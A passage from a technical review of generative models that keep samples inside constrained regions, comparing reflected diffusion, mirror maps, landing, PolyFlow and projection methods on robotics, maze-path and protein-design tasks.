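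Both constructions were compared with an ordinary diffusion model on artificial data with two peaks. The allowed regions were cubes and simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts). The table gives the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between generated and real samples, so lower is better. Neither confined model generated any samples outside the allowed region.

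| Region | Log-barrier | Reflected | Ordinary | Violations, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.066 | 0.055 | 0.062 | 1.2% |
| Cube, 3 dimensions | 0.209 | 0.080 | 0.076 | 1.5% |
| Cube, 10 dimensions | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.081 | 3.6% |
| Simplex, 2 dimensions | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.055 | 3.6% |
| Simplex, 3 dimensions | 0.238 | 0.181 | 0.068 | 3.7% |
| Simplex, 10 dimensions | 0.275 | 0.290 | 0.060 | 7.4% |

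Reflection fitted better than the barrier everywhere except on the ten-dimensional simplex. In ten dimensions, both fitted far worse than the ordinary model. Fishman and colleagues suggest that this happened because their data lay farther from the walls in higher dimensions, which made the constraint less relevant, and because they used settings tuned for ordinary diffusion. A designer with these data would have done better to train the ordinary model and discard its forbidden samples, which would have taken at most 1.08 draws per accepted sample.

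The real data came from robotics, where an ellipse can summarise how easily an arm moves or pushes in each direction. A designer may want to limit the ellipse's size. Fishman and colleagues described each ellipse by a triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries and a bounded sum of squares, and modelled it together with the arm's position in the plane. The discrepancy was 0.161 with reflection and 0.247 with the barrier.

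They also applied the constructions to protein loops, chains of fixed-length links whose two ends must stay in place. This constraint is awkward to express in atom positions, so they changed coordinates to get a region that the methods can handle. They joined one end of the chain to each of the other joints, which divides the loop into triangles. The lengths of these connecting lines only have to satisfy the triangle inequalities, so the allowed lengths form a convex polytope, and the remaining angles can take any value.

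### Mirror maps

Mirror diffusion models, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, confine the samples but not the noise. For a convex region, the gradient of a suitable function φ maps the inside of C one-to-one onto the whole space. The designer converts the training data with y = ∇φ(x), trains an ordinary diffusion model on y, and converts each finished sample back. On the interval from 0 to 1, φ(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) gives

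y = ln(x / (1 − x)) and x = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)).

Each step of the sampler is an ordinary denoising step in y. If the final y is 3, the sample is 0.953. Every value of y gives a sample inside the interval, regardless of the network or the number of steps. The sample's density is q(x) = p(y) / (x(1 − x)), where p is the density of y, so computing it requires no integral over C.

The difficulty is at the boundary. A data point at 0.999 maps to 6.9, one at 0.999999 to 13.8, and one exactly on the boundary to infinity. Black pixels and robot joints resting at their limits lie exactly on the boundary. Mapping a region to a cube in order to use reflection there causes a related problem. *Reflected Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (Häggbom, Nyquist and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from *Reflected Schrödinger Bridge for Constrained Generative Modeling* (2024) that, for a simplex, the transformed density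 can grow without bound in places, which makes it harder to learn.

Feng and colleagues' neural approximate mirror maps (2025) replace the formula with a learned map and a learned inverse. The method can be used where no exact mirror map is known, but it no longer strictly guarantees that samples lie in C, because the learned inverse can return a point slightly outside it. Huan and colleagues class it among methods that need a differentiable distance to the allowed region.

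### Why one invertible map cannot cover a street map

Exact mirror maps, normalising flows and flow-matching models with smooth velocity fields are all continuous maps with continuous inverses. If such a map starts from the whole space, its image cannot have a hole or consist of separate pieces.

A rope laid in a closed loop around a building in the middle of a square cannot shrink to a point without passing through the building, whereas any loop in an empty plane can shrink to a point. If a map T took the plane onto exactly the square without the building, its inverse would carry the rope to a loop in the plane. T would then carry each stage of that loop's shrinking back into the square, and the rope would shrink to a point without touching the building, which is impossible, so no such T exists. The same argument works for an obstacle floating in a three-dimensional room, with a closed balloon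 around the obstacle in place of the rope.

With separate pieces, the map has to cross the gap between them, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, so some leak always remains.

A hole does not force a leak in the same way. Cutting the region along a line from the building to the outer edge would remove the hole. Because the line has no area, a map that covered everything except the line would miss no probability. But two positions a centimetre apart on either side of the cut would come from base points far apart, and a network would struggle to learn such a map. Convex polytopes have neither holes nor gaps, so flow matching inside them, as in PolyFlow, does not face this limit.

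Reflected diffusion avoids the limit by starting inside C, where a random path can go around a building, but the theory is less complete for such regions. Lou and Ermon's conditions guarantee a well-defined process if, at every boundary point, a ball of some fixed size fits on the forbidden side and touches that point. A round building meets this condition, but a rectangular one does not, because no ball inside it can touch a corner. This is probably a limitation of the theorem more than of the method, since a random path in the plane almost never hits a given point.

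A reflected path cannot cross between separate pieces of the allowed region, so the designer has to start the right share of samples in each piece, for instance by using the share of the training data found there. Training is also slower on a map with obstacles, because the topological limit rules out the method Lou and Ermon use to extend their fast score formula to other regions. They map each region smoothly onto a cube, which has no holes, whereas obstacles leave holes in the allowed region.

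### Rejecting a step instead of reflecting it

Reflection requires a program to find where each step first meets a wall, which is slow for a boundary with thousands of edges, such as a coastline. The Metropolis sampler that Fishman and colleagues published later in 2023 needs less. As Nordenhög and Sharma describe it, the sampler proposes an ordinary random step and rejects it if it violates the constraint. In the simplest version, the point then stays where it is:

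x_new = x + g · √h · z if this point is in C, and x otherwise.

This noising step leaves the uniform distribution unchanged because moves from x to y and from y to x are equally likely. Generation adds the learned drift to the proposal. The method needs only a yes-or-no test of whether a point is in C. Huan and colleagues use the same test for their penalty, but here every sample is allowed.

The rejection test checks only the end of each step, so a long step can jump over a thin wall. The final sample is still allowed, and jumps can even help the noise spread between separate pieces of the allowed region. However, because of these jumps, the path is not a safe route for a robot. For small steps near a smooth wall, rejection approximates reflection.

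### Giving the sample a velocity

Nordenhög and Sharma (October 2025) add noise to a velocity v instead of the position x:

dx = v dt and dv = −γv dt + √(2γ) dW,

where γ is friction and W is Brownian motion. When x hits a wall, the process replaces v with v − 2(v·n)n, as if a ball had bounced off it. To generate a sample, one version of their sampler repeats the following step:

1. Adjust the velocity using the learned score.
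2. Move the position in a straight line for half the step, bouncing off any wall.
3. Apply the friction term and fresh noise to the velocity.
4. Move the position for the other half.
5. Adjust the velocity again.

The network now learns the score of the velocity, which has no bounds, so the troublesome boundary integral disappears from the loss.

In one test, Nordenhög and Sharma centred four narrow Gaussians on the sides of a square and removed the points outside it. An ordinary diffusion model put 37.4% of its samples outside the square. The velocity samplers put none there, and their maximum mean discrepancy was between 0.003 and 0.009, compared with 0.162 for reflected diffusion, which adds noise to position, and 0.145 for the ordinary model. All the models were trained for only 5,000 iterations, and reflected diffusion might have caught up with more training. On a subset of handwritten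 digits, the velocity model had an FID of 69.9 and a clipped ordinary model 185.8, both poor scores. Nordenhög and Sharma acknowledge that they ran no large-scale experiments.

### Landing on non-convex regions

Jeon, Muehlebach and Tao (2026), in *Efficient Diffusion Models under Nonconvex Equality and Inequality Constraints via Landing*, deal with regions defined by smooth functions, where every allowed x satisfies h(x) = 0 and g(x) ≤ 0. Projecting a point onto such a region can require many iterations, and sometimes the solver fails. Their April 2026 method instead adds a drift that makes any violation decay:

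dJ = −α σ(t)² J dt.

J contains the values of h and, for each inequality that x has reached or violated, g + ε. The landing rate α sets how fast violations shrink, σ is the noise strength, and ε is a small margin that makes the drift continue until x is slightly inside. While an inequality is active, the method also removes the part of the noise that points across the boundary.

Suppose a round pillar has radius 1, so that g is 1 minus the distance from its centre, and a sample has strayed inside to a distance of 0.95. If ε = 0.01 and α σ² times the step length is 0.5, each step halves g + ε, from 0.06 to 0.03, 0.015 and then 0.0075. Ignoring other movement, the sample moves to a distance of 0.98, then 0.995, then 1.0025, where it is allowed again. If generation ended after either of the first two steps, the sample would still be in the forbidden region.

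Jeon and colleagues combined landing with a velocity variable and tested it on trajectories for a robot arm with seven joints, using up to 560 numbers per trajectory. The average violation was 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ for inequalities and 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for equalities, compared with 0.005 and 0.83 for an ordinary diffusion model. The distribution was also closer to the data, with a Jensen–Shannon distance (zero for a perfect match) of 0.391 for the longest trajectories, compared with 0.740 for the best competitor. Projecting an ordinary diffusion model's samples failed on this task.

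For alanine dipeptide, a small molecule, landing took 0.13 milliseconds per sample, while a version that projected at every step took 1.13 milliseconds and failed on 20% of its trajectories. On curved surfaces represented by a neural network, landing sampled up to 47 times as fast as an earlier model that projected at every step.

These experiments report the average size of violations, not the share of samples that violate a constraint, so the probability of a violation could still be well above zero even with averages this small. An arm that exceeds a limit by a billionth of a radian is harmless in practice, and a designer can tighten the limits slightly to absorb such errors. Tightening does not guarantee that samples satisfy the original limits, because nothing bounds the largest error.

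### Reflected bridges between two data sets

A Schrödinger bridge is a random process that carries one distribution to another while staying as close as possible to a reference process, usually Brownian motion. For example, it can turn images of cats into images of wild animals. The 2024 paper on reflected bridges allowed fairly general regions, but its training method simulated and stored whole paths and used computationally demanding derivatives. In July 2026, Häggbom and colleagues made training less demanding by restricting the region to a cube and the reference process to reflected Brownian motion.

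The method draws a point on a path between two endpoints without simulating the path. To unfold the reflections, it randomly chooses one of the mirror images of the final endpoint, with nearer images more likely. It then draws a point on an ordinary Brownian path to that image and folds the point back into the cube. Training still has to simulate paths to obtain new pairs of endpoints.

Using reflection to guarantee that samples stay inside a cube added very little to the training time, which rose from 31.5 to 32 hours for digits and letters and from 108 to 109 hours for animals. FID improved in three of the four translation directions but worsened from 31.5 to 33.8 for wild animals to cats. Without reflection, every generated digit and letter had at least one pixel out of range, but usually by only 0.002 to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clipping would also have removed these violations.

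### Which guarantees survive finite steps

In continuous time, the exact versions of all these processes stay inside C if they start there. In a computer simulation with finite steps and an imperfect score, this guarantee depends on how each step ends.

| Method | What the designer must know | Can a finished sample be forbidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected diffusion, with or without velocity | Where a straight line meets the boundary, and the normal there | No, if the bouncing continues until the step ends inside |
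| Log-barrier diffusion | The distance to every wall of a convex polytope | No, because of the correction after each step |
| Metropolis sampler | A yes-or-no test | No |
| Exact mirror map | A formula for the map and its inverse on a convex region | No |
| Learned mirror map | A differentiable distance to C | Yes |
| Landing | Smooth constraint functions and their gradients | Yes, usually by a tiny amount |
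| Reflected bridge matching | That the region is a cube | No |

The condition on bouncing excludes a common shortcut that reflects each step only once. On the interval from 0 to 1, a step of 1.3 from 0.9 ends at 2.2, and a single reflection at 1 sends it to −0.2, which is still outside the interval. Small steps make this very rare but still possible.

Reflected diffusion also has a deterministic sampler, which is faster and can compute exact likelihoods in continuous time. It follows

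dx = [f − ½g² ∇ ln p_t(x)] dt

and has no boundary term. Without drift, the true score has no component across the wall, so exact paths never leave C. In practice, fitting and integration errors can still carry a sample out, as in ordinary flow matching, unless the program also corrects each step.

Nordenhög and Sharma tested another sampler that relies on continuous time. It pushes samples strongly inward near the wall but does not check where each step ends. Although they observed a violation rate of 0.00%, each step includes unbounded Gaussian noise, so a large enough draw can still carry a sample through the wall.

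## Flow matching inside a convex polytope: PolyFlow

PolyFlow, the flow-matching method of Ma and colleagues, computes the distance to the boundary before each step and then moves only part of that distance. Reflected diffusion instead reflects a step back inside after it hits the boundary. PolyFlow requires the allowed region to be a convex polytope, given as a list of inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ.

### One step at a time

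Each sample starts at a uniformly random point of the largest ball that fits inside the polytope. A linear program, a standard and fast type of optimisation problem, finds this ball, and it has to run only once if the polytope stays the same. Generation then takes T steps, ten in most of the experiments. Each step works as follows:

1. A network reads the current point x, the step number and the inequalities, and outputs a direction d and a number γ between 0 and 1.
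2. A calculation called ray shooting follows the ray from x in direction d to the point z where it meets the boundary.
3. The sample moves the fraction γ of the way to z, so x_new = x + γ(z − x).

To find z, a program computes how far the ray can go before it breaks each inequality and takes the smallest result:

λ* = min (bᵢ − aᵢ·x) / (aᵢ·d) over all i with aᵢ·d > 0, and z = x + λ*·d.

The numerator is the room left in front of wall i, and the denominator is how fast the ray approaches it. The minimum leaves out walls with aᵢ·d ≤ 0 because the ray runs parallel to them or away from them.

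For example, in a square that runs from 0 to 1 on both axes, the ray from x = (0.6, 0.5) in the direction d = (2, 1) reaches the right wall at (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2 and the top wall at (1 − 0.5)/1 = 0.5. The smaller value is λ* = 0.2, so z = (1, 0.7). If γ = 0.25, the new point is (0.7, 0.55). Adding d to x would have given (2.6, 1.5), which is outside the square. The length of d has no effect, because doubling d halves λ* and leaves z unchanged.

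The new point always lies on the line segment between x and z. Both x and z are allowed, and the region is convex, so the new point is allowed too. This holds at every step, so a sample that starts inside the region also finishes inside. The argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the guarantee holds even before training.

Staying inside the polytope depends on using the exact distance to the nearest wall, or an underestimate of it. Ma and colleagues tested two smooth approximations of this distance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. One always underestimates the distance, and it kept every trajectory within the limits. The other takes a weighted average of the distances to all the walls, which can be larger than the distance to the nearest one, and only 70.5% of its trajectories stayed within the limits.

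Training resembles ordinary flow matching. It pairs a starting point x₀ with a data point x₁, places x on the line between them, and adjusts the network so that γ(z − x) approximates (x₁ − x₀)/T. Gradients pass through the ray-shooting formula except where a ray hits an edge shared by two walls.

### What discrete time changes

An ordinary flow-matching model defines a smooth path, which its sampler follows only approximately. PolyFlow's T steps are themselves the model, so there is no underlying path to approximate. Integration error therefore cannot move a sample outside the polytope, but a related error remains in the distribution.

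At each point, the network learns the average of the updates (x₁ − x₀)/T over all the pairs whose lines pass through that point at that step. Following these averages gives the right distribution at every moment in continuous time, but generally not with finite steps. For example, if T = 1 and the pairs are random, the average update moves every x₀ to the mean of the data.

More steps restore the spread. For example, if the starting points and the data both follow a standard normal distribution (which is not confined to a polytope), the samples should have a standard deviation of 1, but they have 0 with one step, 0.5 with two and 0.88 with ten. An ordinary flow has the same error if its sampler takes the same number of equal straight steps. PolyFlow removes the constraint violations that such steps cause, but it does not reduce this error.

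A theorem bounds the inaccuracy. Let W(t) be the 2-Wasserstein distance after t steps between the correct distribution and the one that the average updates produce. This is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, under the best possible plan. Then

W(t + 1) ≤ (1 + L) · W(t) + E(t).

The theorem assumes a limit, L, on how fast the average update can change from point to point. E(t) is the root-mean-square difference between an individual pair's update and the average update at the same point.

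Ma and colleagues write in their main text that E(t) is small once the training loss has been minimised, but in their proof they call it irreducible. The proof is right, because two pairs whose lines cross have different updates at the crossing and no network can match both. The bound is also loose. In the ten-step normal example it is at least 1.2, while the actual distance is 0.12. Taking more steps does not bring the bound down to zero, because each E(t) shrinks in proportion to 1/T but the bound adds up T of them. The theorem covers only the ideal average, so a real network's fitting error is additional.

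Pairing each starting point with a nearby data point can reduce E(t), because fewer lines cross. On HalfCheetah this lowered the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 2.643 to 2.488 but left the Wasserstein distance almost unchanged. *Transition Matching* (2025) might offer a more thorough remedy. It is a discrete-time framework that learns a probability distribution for the next step instead of a single average. PolyFlow could probably use such random steps without losing its guarantee, since every direction and every fraction is safe.

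The other theorem is about safety. If the region is convex and the update for each individual pair keeps the point inside, then the average update does too, because an average of allowed points in a convex region is allowed. Straight lines between allowed starting points and allowed data meet this condition. The ideal update therefore never conflicts with the constraint built into the network. A trained network only approximates the ideal update, so the theorem alone does not make it safe. Ray shooting does, even when some of the training data are forbidden and the theorem's assumption fails.

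### The maze comparison

In the main test, a model had to generate a 300-point path through a maze from one corner to the opposite corner. The 1,000 training paths came from a version of the maze with corridors 0.4 metres wider, so some broke the test's constraints. A path counted as safe only if it satisfied every constraint.

The competitors were a plain flow-matching model and two kinds of corrected model. FlowTrunc projects forbidden points back into the allowed region after each step. SafeFlow and the three versions of SafeDiffuser (RoSD, ReSD and TVSD) add a steering term that pushes samples away from walls. The table compares all the models at ten steps and also gives the competitors' results at their usual settings, 200 steps for the flow models and 256 for SafeDiffuser. Times are for 200 paths.

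| Method | Safe paths, 10 steps | Wasserstein distance | KL divergence | Seconds | Safe paths, usual steps | Seconds, usual steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyFlow, attention | 100% | 0.041 | 0.134 | 2.11 | 100% | 2.11 |
| PolyFlow, simpler encoder | 100% | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.58 | 100% | 0.58 |
| Plain flow matching | 84.5% | 0.054 | 0.266 | 0.32 | 76.5% | 3.65 |
| FlowTrunc | 0% | 0.895 | 7.860 | 0.36 | 0% | 3.69 |
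| SafeFlow | 53.0% | 0.348 | 3.140 | 7.56 | 96.5% | 153.50 |
| SafeDiffuser, RoSD | 99.0% | 0.124 | 50.200 | 1.12 | 98.0% | 10.30 |
| SafeDiffuser, ReSD | 14.5% | 1.800 | 2.720 | 8.93 | 34.0% | 73.46 |
| SafeDiffuser, TVSD | 0% | 2.450 | 3.740 | 2.56 | 94.5% | 57.52 |

The two PolyFlow versions differ in how the network processes the inequalities. The simpler version was faster and matched the data more closely. At ten steps, it was about 13 times as fast as SafeFlow and twice as fast as RoSD, the safest competitor. Plain flow matching was even faster, but about one in six of its paths was unsafe.

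FlowTrunc's score of 0% suggests that its projection was inexact or used different walls from the test, since otherwise every finished point would be allowed. The methods also received different descriptions of the maze. The steering methods worked with rounded approximations of the walls, whereas PolyFlow received a suitable rectangle for each of the 300 points. The extra information probably helped PolyFlow both match the data and stay safe.

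To test how much of plain flow matching's problem comes from its steps, Ma and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they removed all unsafe paths from the training data, trained for longer and used a more accurate solver. The share of safe paths was 0% with one step, 75.5% with ten, and 94.5% with both 100 and 500. Since the extra steps beyond 100 didn't help, the remaining 5.5% of paths were presumably unsafe because of fitting error. Following the flow closely for the first nine tenths and then finishing in one step reduced the safe share to 79.0%. A long step therefore does the most harm during the final approach to data near a wall.

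### Walking and running robots

In five simulated robot tasks, PolyFlow and all three constrained competitors generated only safe trajectories. The share of safe trajectories from plain flow matching ranged from 98.5% on the easiest task to zero on HalfCheetah. PolyFlow took 0.08 to 0.09 seconds per batch, and the next fastest constrained method took 0.4 to 0.9 seconds. PolyFlow was faster because it took only ten steps. GaugeFlow, a constrained competitor that maps the polytope to a ball and corrects samples there, took many more steps, although each was faster than a PolyFlow step.

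PolyFlow matched the data best among the constrained methods on four of the five tasks and worst on HalfCheetah. Nearly all recorded HalfCheetah behaviour seems to break the limits, so any safe model has to differ from the data there. Comparing each model only with the data that stays within the limits would have separated this unavoidable difference from real errors.

For the hopping and walking robots, the constraints applied to predicted heights and speeds, so a robot could still break the limits when its actual motion differed from the prediction. On the harder hopping task, PolyFlow's robot broke the limits up to 33% of the time, compared with 35% for plain flow matching, although its largest violation was less than a third as large. On HalfCheetah, the constraints applied directly to the motor commands, and the robot never broke them. It scored an average of 2,977 points over ten runs,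 compared with 724 for plain flow matching. Ma and colleagues suggest that the constraint steered the model away from unsafe behaviour that also scored badly.

The last robot is a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2. To keep a foot from slipping, the sideways force on it must stay below the downward force multiplied by the friction coefficient. A program uses the robot's current posture and speed to convert this rule into linear inequalities on the motor commands. The polytope therefore changes at every control step, and PolyFlow generates one command at a time. Giving the network the inequalities as input helped on this robot, which lasted 305 to 311 control steps on average with them and 227 without them.

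### What a polytope can and cannot describe

In a convex region, PolyFlow's formula can move x to any other allowed point y in one step, unless y is on the boundary. The network can choose d = y − x, so that the ray from x passes through y before reaching z, and set γ to the distance from x to y divided by the distance from x to z. Boundary points are excluded because they need γ = 1, and the sigmoid that produces γ stays below 1. In principle, even a single step could spread the ball over the data, so the collapse to the mean at T = 1 comes from the training loss, not the formula.

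Schneider and Kuhn (2026) accept the same limit at the boundary for networks that output a single answer, in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*. Their layer shrinks the whole space along rays from a fixed interior point until it fits inside the convex region. They contrast it with layers such as *RAYEN* (2023), which map all raw outputs beyond the boundary on a ray to the same boundary point, so training gets no signal about how far to move along the ray. PolyFlow avoids this problem because γ sets the step length separately.

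The more serious restriction is that the region must be convex. In a nonconvex region, stopping each ray at the first obstacle would still keep every step from ending in an obstacle, but samples could pile up in front of one. For example, if half the recorded pedestrians pass to the left of a pillar and half to the right, the average update can point straight at the pillar.

To handle the maze, Ma and colleagues cover its free space with the largest possible empty rectangles, which may overlap. Starting at the beginning of a recorded path, they choose the rectangle that the path stays in longest, assign it to the points up to where the path leaves, and repeat from there. In one example this takes seven rectangles. Each point of the path then has to stay in its assigned rectangle, and these conditions together define a convex polytope in 600 dimensions, two for each point.

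This choice fixes the route and much of the timing. A sequence of rectangles that passes a building on the left gives every path on the right probability zero, even if half of all pedestrians go that way. It also excludes a slow walker who is still in the second corridor when the sequence has moved on to the third. The method also needs a path before it can choose the rectangles. For a forecast at a junction, a designer could have a classifier assign probabilities to several sequences, mask any impossible ones, sample one of the rest, and use PolyFlow within it. The forecast could then include several routes, but it would still depend on which sequences were listed.

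The guarantee again covers only the points of a path, not the lines between them. Suppose one corridor is the rectangle 0 ≤ x ≤ 3, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, and the next is the rectangle 2 ≤ x ≤ 3, 0 ≤ y ≤ 3. The points (1.5, 0.9) and (2.1, 1.8) each lie in a corridor, but their midpoint (1.8, 1.35) lies in neither. A designer can prevent this by requiring the point where the path changes corridors to lie in both. Both ends of each line then lie in the same corridor, so the line does too, and the polytope stays convex.

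*Gauge Flow Matching* (Li, Liang and Chen, 2026) extends the ball-mapping approach behind GaugeFlow to some non-convex regions, including star-convex ones. A region is star-convex if it contains a point that can be joined to every other point in the region by a straight line that stays inside. A square with a building in the middle is not star-convex, because from any position in the square, the building blocks the straight line to some other part of it.

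### Universal approximation under constraints

Standard universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. But the network's outputs can still fall slightly outside the allowed region. *Universal Approximation Under Constraints is Possible with Transformers* (Kratsios, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves a version in which every output is allowed. The allowed region can have any shape, as long as it is bounded and includes its edge.

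The model has a fixed list of allowed points, and the network gives each point a probability. A random draw from the list is always allowed. In a convex region, the model can instead output the average of the points, weighted by their probabilities, so it doesn't need a random draw. In a non-convex region, this average can be forbidden. For example, the average of a path that passes a building on the left and one that passes it on the right can run through the building.

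Randomness also removes a topological obstacle. Suppose a robot has to choose where to cross a wall with two doors. As the input changes gradually, a continuous deterministic network can't switch from one door to the other without outputting a point inside the wall. If the output is random, the probability of choosing the left door can fall smoothly from 1 to 0 while every sample stays in a doorway.

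The main theorem assumes that the target function is smooth and always takes allowed values, and that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates can fit the allowed region into a flat space, possibly of lower dimension. Under these assumptions, the expected distance between a random draw and the correct answer can be made as small as desired for all inputs at once. Because the theorem assumes one correct answer per input, it does not show that the model can learn a distribution with several likely answers. A finite list has no density, so this model cannot be compared with others by log-likelihood.

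Later results cover other convex cases. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (2025) proves universal approximation for linear constraints that change with the input, and Schneider and Kuhn prove the same for their layer. These theorems also concern single answers, so they do not show that PolyFlow can reproduce every distribution inside a polytope.

Such theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The list of points in the proof by Kratsios and colleagues can also be very long, because its length grows as a power of the desired accuracy and the exponent increases with the dimension. In practice, they take the list from the training data and train the network as a classifier that picks the nearest point.

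They tested this on 500 random functions with 1,000 inputs each, whose outputs had to lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. The random model's outputs were always on the sphere, while an ordinary network's were 0.274 away from it on average and an ordinary transformer's 0.822. The random model also had the largest mean squared error, 0.657, compared with 0.384 for the network and 0.334 for the transformer. If the error is an average over the three coordinates and the targets are spread evenly over the sphere, always answering with the centre would score 0.333, and picking a random point on the surface would score about 0.667. None of the models therefore seems to have learned much about the functions. The test shows that the constraint holds in practice, but not that training can make such a model accurate.

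## Projecting samples back into the allowed region

PolyFlow requires a convex polytope and a network built for the purpose. Projection works with any model that outputs a point, as long as a program can find the nearest allowed point. It replaces a sample x with the solution of an optimisation problem:

P(x) = the point y in C that minimises ½‖y − x‖².

Projecting a sample onto an interval is ordinary clipping. Projecting onto a convex polytope means solving a quadratic program, which standard solvers do quickly. If a convex region includes its boundary, every x has exactly one nearest point in the region. If the region excludes its boundary, a forbidden sample has no nearest allowed point, so the projection has to leave the small margin ε described earlier for strict inequalities.

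When the allowed region is non-convex, a sample outside it can have several nearest allowed points. For example, the centre of a round pillar is equally far from every point on its rim. If two consecutive positions on a path lie just either side of that centre, projection can move them to opposite sides of the pillar, and the line between them still crosses it.

The nearest point also depends on the units. If a sample contains a position in metres and a speed, switching the speed from metres per second to kilometres per hour makes every change in speed count 3.6 times as much. The projection then changes the position more and the speed less.

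### What projection does to a distribution

Projection leaves allowed samples in place and moves forbidden ones to the boundary. The boundary has no area but receives the entire violation probability e, so the result has no ordinary density. Truncation instead spreads the same probability over the whole allowed region in proportion to q.

The half-normal example, in which the ordinary Gaussian puts 9.3% of its probability below zero, shows the difference.

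| | Data | Gaussian, truncated | Gaussian, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of exactly zero | 0 | 0 | 9.3% |
| Probability from 0 to 0.1 | 8.0% | 3.4% | 12.3% |
| Mean | 0.798 | 0.908 | 0.824 |
| Standard deviation | 0.603 | 0.513 | 0.555 |

Projection puts too much probability near the wall, while truncation puts too little there. Projection gives a mean and standard deviation closer to those of the data because it moves each forbidden sample as little as possible, whereas truncation in effect redraws the sample from the whole allowed region.

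Log-likelihood can't compare projection and truncation fairly, because it requires a density and the projected distribution has one only away from the wall. That density is still the original q, so scoring the data with it gives −0.913 nats, the same as before projection. Truncation raises the score to −0.815 nats.

In more than one dimension, projected samples also collect at corners. Suppose a model predicts two joint angles as independent Gaussians, and each joint's limits lie one standard deviation either side of the mean. After projection, 46.6% of the samples are strictly inside the limits, 43.3% have one joint exactly at a limit, and 10.1% have both. A robot arm may well rest at its limits, but a pedestrian forecast with the same pattern would place many people against walls and in corners.

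### Projecting after every denoising step

In 2024, the usual remedy for a diffusion model was to project the finished sample once. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto showed that this could move samples far from the data, as Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, recount. At NeurIPS that year, they introduced projected diffusion models, which project after every step:

x_new = P(x + γ · s(x, t) + √(2γ) · z),

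where s is the learned score, γ is the step size and z is a standard normal draw. Without the noise, this is projected gradient ascent on the log-likelihood: each step moves towards more probable points, and the projection returns it to C. The last operation is a projection, so the finished sample is allowed whenever that projection succeeds.

The method's convergence guarantees apply to convex regions, where projection never moves two points further apart. Samples that converge to the allowed region do not necessarily follow the truncated distribution, but they can come close if the method takes small steps at a fixed noise level, because projected steps then approximate reflected diffusion, whose long-run density is the truncated one. In the half-normal example, steps whose random part has a standard deviation of 0.1 would leave about 2% of samples exactly on the wall, compared with 9.3%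 for a single projection at the end. Halving that standard deviation roughly halves the percentage on the wall.

The difficulty comes earlier, when the samples are mostly noise. Suppose the allowed values run from 2 to 3 and generation starts from a standard normal distribution. Projection moves 97.7% of the starting points to exactly 2. Training did not include noisy data distributed like this, so the network's predictions there are unreliable. *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints* (Christopher, Seamann and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that projecting intermediate states biases the samples because those states concentrate near the boundary.

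### The protein study

Christopher and Fioretto, who helped invent projected diffusion, were also on the team that reported its failure on proteins in October 2025. The team used RFDiffusion, a diffusion model that generates protein backbones. In one task, the global constraint in the table required every atom to lie inside a box but outside a cone cut into it. The cone represents space that a small molecule needs. The local constraints required realistic bond lengths and angles between neighbouring atoms.

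| Method | Global constraint met | Realistic structures |
|---|---|---|
| RFDiffusion | 0% | 100% |
| RFDiffusion with two kinds of steering | 27.4% | 93.8% |
| Projection at every step, global and local constraints | 0%, never converged | none to assess |
| Projection at every step, global constraint only | 100% | 0% |
| The new method | 100% | 97.8% |

With both sets of constraints, the projection did not converge for any sample at any step. With the global constraint alone, it always succeeded, but atoms crowded along the edges of the box and the surface of the cone. The same crowding occurred in the half-normal example, and here it made every structure useless.

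The new method does not require noisy structures to be allowed. Each step has three parts:

1. The network predicts the clean structure x̂ from the noisy one.
2. A correction moves x̂ towards the allowed region.
3. The program adds noise to the corrected structure, bringing it to the next, slightly lower noise level.

The correction chooses the y that minimises

‖y − x̂‖² / (2η) + (w/2) · (distance from y to C)²,

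where η reflects how little the program trusts the network's prediction and w is a penalty weight. If x̂ lies at distance d from a convex region, the result lies at distance d / (1 + wη), so wη = 9 removes 90% of the violation. Raising w during generation tightens the constraint as the predictions improve. An infinite w gives exact projection, and the protein study used this for the last step.

In the box task, w was infinite from the start, so the success there did not come from a softer correction. The method projected clean predictions instead of noisy states, but it also had two other advantages. Its projection moved helices and sheets as rigid pieces and let the flexible links between them absorb the change, and it used both kinds of steering. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from projecting clean predictions.

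The second task was to extend a protein so that it formed hydrogen bonds with a given peptide, a short chain of amino acids. Bonds between distant parts easily conflict with the local geometry, so Christopher and colleagues split the correction between two copies of the structure, one for the local rules and one for the bonds. The program uses a running record of the differences between the copies to pull them together. One round of this per denoising step was enough to satisfy the bond constraints in all 31,000 designs across 31 targets. Only 21.0% of the designs were realistic, but no competing method produced any design that met the constraints.

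On one target, the share of realistic structures fell from 80% with one round of correction to 70% with two and 40.7% with three, although every structure still met the constraints. The method was also slow, taking 98 minutes per usable structure in the box task and 935 in the bond task on a slice of one graphics card. Its theory assumes that each point close to the allowed region has a unique nearest allowed point, and Christopher and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail for proteins.

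### HardFlow: constraining only the end of the path

HardFlow starts from the same observation, that only the finished sample has to be allowed. Li and colleagues describe the ideal version as a control problem. A correction u is added to the learned velocity v at every moment, and the program looks for the corrections that minimise

cost of the final sample + (w/2) · ∫ ‖u‖² dt,

subject to the final sample lying in C. The integral keeps the path close to the one that the model would have taken by itself. The cost can express a preference, such as a short route.

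HardFlow solves a small problem at each step, because solving this for the whole path at once would require choosing a correction for every coordinate at every step, with a neural network linking them. On the straight paths of ordinary flow matching, the current point x and velocity v give a predicted end, x + (1 − t)v, and a predicted start, x − t·v. HardFlow replaces the predicted end with the best nearby allowed point and recomputes x on the line between the predicted start and the new end.

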